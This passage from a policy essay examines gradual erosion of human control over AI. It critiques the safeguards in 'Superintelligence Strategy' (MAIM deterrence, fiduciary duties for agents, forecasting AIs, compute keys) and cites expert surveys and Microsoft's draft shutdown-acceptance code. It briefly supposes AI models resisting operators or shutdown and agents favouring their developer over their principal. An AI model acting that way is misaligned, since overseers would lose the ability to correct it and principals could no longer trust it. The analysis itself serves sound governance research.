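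Jedlička thinks that fear of AI could change the course of AI. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, perhaps long before it exists. A forecast of disempowerment might then alarm enough people that they prevent it.

Jedlička somewhat overstates how passive society is in Kulveit and colleagues' account, since they do consider strikes, boycotts, protest and regulation. They argue that these checks weaken as people lose economic leverage and as states get better at predicting and stopping unrest. On differences between countries, they warn that those that hold back might lose power to those that don't. But they give few reasons to think the checks would weaken before people used them, so Jedlička has a good point about timing. His examples don't settle the question, though, since the Luddites lost and he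 accepts that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt.

The objection is weaker against erosion of control. People who lose their jobs to AI have an obvious grievance and someone to blame, but an accountant who keeps her job and salary and only approves figures she used to work out has much less reason to resist.

### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. One of the risks was "loss of human agency", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI, feeling disempowered, or becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

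Loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks. Nor was it among the five that the experts gave more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. They gave every risk on the list more than a 5% chance under those conditions, so their estimate for loss of human agency was between 5% and 10%. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy.

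These ratings suggest that the experts saw more urgent dangers, but they are a poor test of erosion. Five years is short for a gradual process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may suit attacks and other security threats better than slow social change. The category also mixes control over important decisions with people's sense of directing their own lives. The absolute figures may be too high, because the experts were specialists in AI risk who rated only the risks they knew best. Such specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than experienced forecasters do.

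The experts were more worried about the competition between AI developers and between states that drives the erosion of control. They rated it among the five most severe risks, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks.

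## What the paper proposes to do about it

Hendrycks and colleagues match each threat with a response in a table. They would counter unleashed agents with nonproliferation (keeping dangerous models and advanced chips away from terrorists) and a runaway intelligence recursion with deterrence. Their response to erosion of control is "Competitiveness (Forecasts + Fiduciary Duties)". Their remedy for depending too much on AI is therefore in the competitiveness chapter, where they urge countries to adopt AI to become richer and stronger.

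### Why deterrence misses erosion

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Any state that tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others would expect them to sabotage the project. Rivals would start by spying on it. They could then corrupt its training data, attack its cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Mowshowitz doubts that this deterrence would work, because states would all have to believe that superintelligence was close and that a rival would attack to prevent it. He points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after gambling, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

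Even if MAIM works, states need a project to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that states can spare data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". This is sensible, because attacking the computers behind a country's payments or hospital bookings would hurt its whole population. But control would erode through these same everyday services.

MAIM could still slow erosion by delaying AI systems good enough to replace senior managers. It could also speed erosion up. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will shift their rivalry towards making chips and drones and building economic strength, but that rivalry pushes companies and armies to delegate more to AI.

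### Three safeguards

Their fullest answer to erosion, the seventh in the appendix, has three steps.

The paper's first proposal is that AI systems must stay under direct human control, as tools and not as independent actors. On its own, this nearly restates the goal, but it does rule out agents that run businesses without human oversight. Hendrycks and colleagues would give every agent an identifier linked to a legal entity with human oversight, and agents would normally refuse to deal with any agent without that link. They would also put off granting AIs rights. Anyone can copy an agent in seconds, while a child takes decades to raise, so AIs that could own property and vote might soon outnumber people.

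The second step is to give AI agents fiduciary duties, like those a lawyer owes a client. An agent would have to act loyally for its principal, the person or company it works for, without serving its own or anyone else's conflicting interests. It would also have to tell the principal what they need to know and get their informed consent to important decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these duties to turn nominal oversight into real authority. They also suggest "human oversight services", in which people would review and approve agents' decisions.

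In the third step, forecasting AIs would estimate where a decision was likely to lead, so that people would not consent to one whose effects they could not foresee.

### One decision, followed through

Suppose a furniture maker spends £5 million a year on hinges and other fittings from a local firm. Its AI purchasing agent proposes switching to a foreign supplier that charges 8% less.

The first safeguard lets the agent recommend the switch, but only the purchasing manager can sign the contract. The second bars the agent from favouring the new supplier to earn its developer a commission. The agent must also tell her that the new supplier has a single factory, and that the local firm will probably close without her orders. A forecasting AI estimates a 10% chance each year of a breakdown at that factory, which would cost the furniture maker £3 million. The switch would save £400,000 a year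 but add an expected annual loss of £300,000, so it would be worth only £100,000 a year. She also could not switch back once the local firm had closed.

This manager is much better placed than one who clicks "accept" by reflex. But her decision depends on the 10% forecast being right. If the true figure is 15%, the expected loss is £450,000 and the switch loses money. She can hardly tell from her own experience which figure is right, since over ten years she would expect one breakdown at 10% and one and a half at 15%. She has to trust the forecaster, which makes her dependent on a second AI.

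"Superintelligence Strategy" offers a partial answer, which is to test forecasting AIs publicly on many subjects and compare the forecasts of AIs built by different organisations. Relying on these forecasts is safer than most kinds of dependence on AI, because people can score a forecast once the outcome is known. Scoring would work well for forecasts of late deliveries, but badly for forecasts of whether an industry could still manage without AI in twenty years, because nobody could score the answer in time. Forecasting AIs trained on similar data might also agree because they share a mistake.

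### What loyalty leaves out

Consent means little if the manager can't understand what the agent discloses. A defender of the proposal would reply that fiduciary law exists for people in her position. Patients can't check a surgeon's judgement, and pensioners can't check every investment their trustees make, but the law protects them by letting a court examine the expert's conduct afterwards. An AI agent is easier to check than a human expert, because a company can run the same agent through a thousand invented purchases to see whether it favours its developer. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about lying, which they think is easier to test for in AIs than in people.

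A court still needs somebody to hold responsible, because an AI agent, unlike a trustee who cheats, has no savings or career to lose. Mowshowitz objects that the proposal does not settle whether the user, the developer or the company deploying the agent is liable for the harm it does. It also does not settle when an agent can sign a contract that binds its owner. With the identifier, the furniture maker would know whom to sue, but not whether it would win. Hendrycks and colleagues do want developers to bear part of the responsibility when someone misuses an AI to cause great harm, such as by making a weapon of mass destruction, but that rule would not cover a bad purchasing decision.

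Even if the law worked perfectly, a more serious problem would remain. Each agent is loyal to its own principal, but erosion comes from what many principals do at once. If the furniture maker's rivals save money by letting AI choose their suppliers, a loyal agent should advise the furniture maker to do the same and explain honestly why. The manager would be well informed and probably right to agree. Every firm in the industry could receive the same good advice, and ten years later perhaps none would know how to buy fittings without AI.

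The agents would also owe the public a duty of reasonable care, but Hendrycks and colleagues limit this to harm in the legal sense, such as breaking criminal law. The duty would therefore not cover a firm's decision to let software choose its suppliers, because that decision is legal.

### Adopting AI quickly and carefully

Hendrycks and colleagues write that "rapid and prudent adoption" of AI will become critical to a nation's strength. Rapid adoption adds to the competitive pressure behind the erosion of control. They could reply that they also ask for prudence, and that they accept that automation reduces human control over particular decisions but want to protect the "pivotal" ones.

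This is reasonable, since people don't need to approve every order of hinges. But few of the small decisions that add up to erosion would seem pivotal at the time. One fix would be to treat each new delegation as pivotal. The furniture maker's directors would not approve individual orders, but they would have to approve letting the AI place them and say how the firm could take the job back. Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose this, though it would fit their scheme.

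The list of metrics in "Superintelligence Strategy" has a similar gap. It includes the number of high-end chips whose location is unknown and the number of attempts it takes to get past a model's safeguards, but nothing that measures erosion. It also includes the percentage of GDP that comes from AI as a sign of economic strength, while Kulveit and colleagues want to track almost the same figure to help estimate how much influence people have lost. A government using only the paper's list could therefore mistake the erosion of control for economic success. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, which would come closer to detecting erosion.

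### Sharing power over the machines

Hendrycks and colleagues also make a more radical suggestion, though not as a remedy for erosion. The state could give each citizen a key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. They prefer this to cash payments alone because a government can later stop paying. The keys would give people leverage like that of workers who can strike, and so replace some of the implicit alignment lost to automation.

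The keys might also help against erosion, because people could use them to switch off only part of the AI in use. Switching off all of it could be ruinous, but if the holders of 5% of the computing power withdrew it, the economy would probably slow down rather than collapse. Many holders would presumably lease out their keys for the income, though, perhaps on contracts too long to let them withdraw in a crisis. A key also would not help its holder understand what the AI was doing or take over its work.

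Kulveit and colleagues are less confident about remedies, and write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They too recommend forecasting tools, along with AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they do not think it is enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend, so they would not consider loyal agents sufficient. They suggest that governments require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors.

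They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, partly because the more a rule costs a company, the harder it will try to get around the rule. In the longer run, they want research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. This addresses the collective problem that fiduciary duties don't cover, but so far it is a research question, not something a legislature could enact.

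### Proposals and practice in 2026

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in February 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind make more practical suggestions. They want systems to deliberately add some friction to approval, but only for uncertain or important decisions, to avoid approval fatigue. The furniture maker's agent might reorder hinges without asking, but require the manager to write down her reasons before changing supplier.

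One proposal covers liability, which matters more when agents pass work to other agents. At set points in the chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything done further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. This partly answers Mowshowitz, although some person or company would still need enough money to pay for any damage.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes "safety floors", the measure that most directly addresses the competition behind the erosion of control. These would require checks on certain kinds of tasks, such as financial transactions, and nobody could skip the checks to save time. A firm's domestic rivals would face the same requirements, but foreign rivals under looser rules would still have an advantage.

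To preserve skills, Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that the AI could do more efficiently, and choosing tasks for junior staff that stretch their abilities. This need not take much staff time. If an AI handles 1,000 invoices a day and passes 20 of them to staff, who spend 10 minutes on each, the work takes less than half of one person's day. The firm would keep the knowledge of how to process invoices, but not the 21 people it would need to process them all by hand if the AI failed. Tomašev and colleagues offer all this as a design and have not tried it in a company.

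Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. The draft covers the company's in-house AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). It is 37 pages long and should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The company is still asking for comments (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). Models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026).

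These rules resemble the first of the three safeguards, and they would be valuable if a model resisted its operators. They would do much less about erosion, because a customer whose business cannot run without a model gains little if the model does not resist being switched off.

Few large companies publicly mention the problem. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. The sample was the world's 100 largest companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. Among the top 100, 41 acknowledged the risk of discrimination by AI, but only four acknowledged loss of human agency, the category that includes delegating key decisions to AI. All four were in the information sector, which covers software, telecommunications and similar businesses. An estimated 0.4% of the largest 1,000 companies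 acknowledged this risk. Yet experts surveyed by the same team rated the responsibility of companies that deploy AI for addressing it at 4.2 out of 5.

The study measured what companies say in public, which may differ from what they do. A bank could train its staff every month to work without AI and never mention it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure to reduce AI risks. But Saeri and colleagues found that companies rarely said which risk a measure was for, so outsiders cannot tell whether any has prepared to take decisions back from AI.
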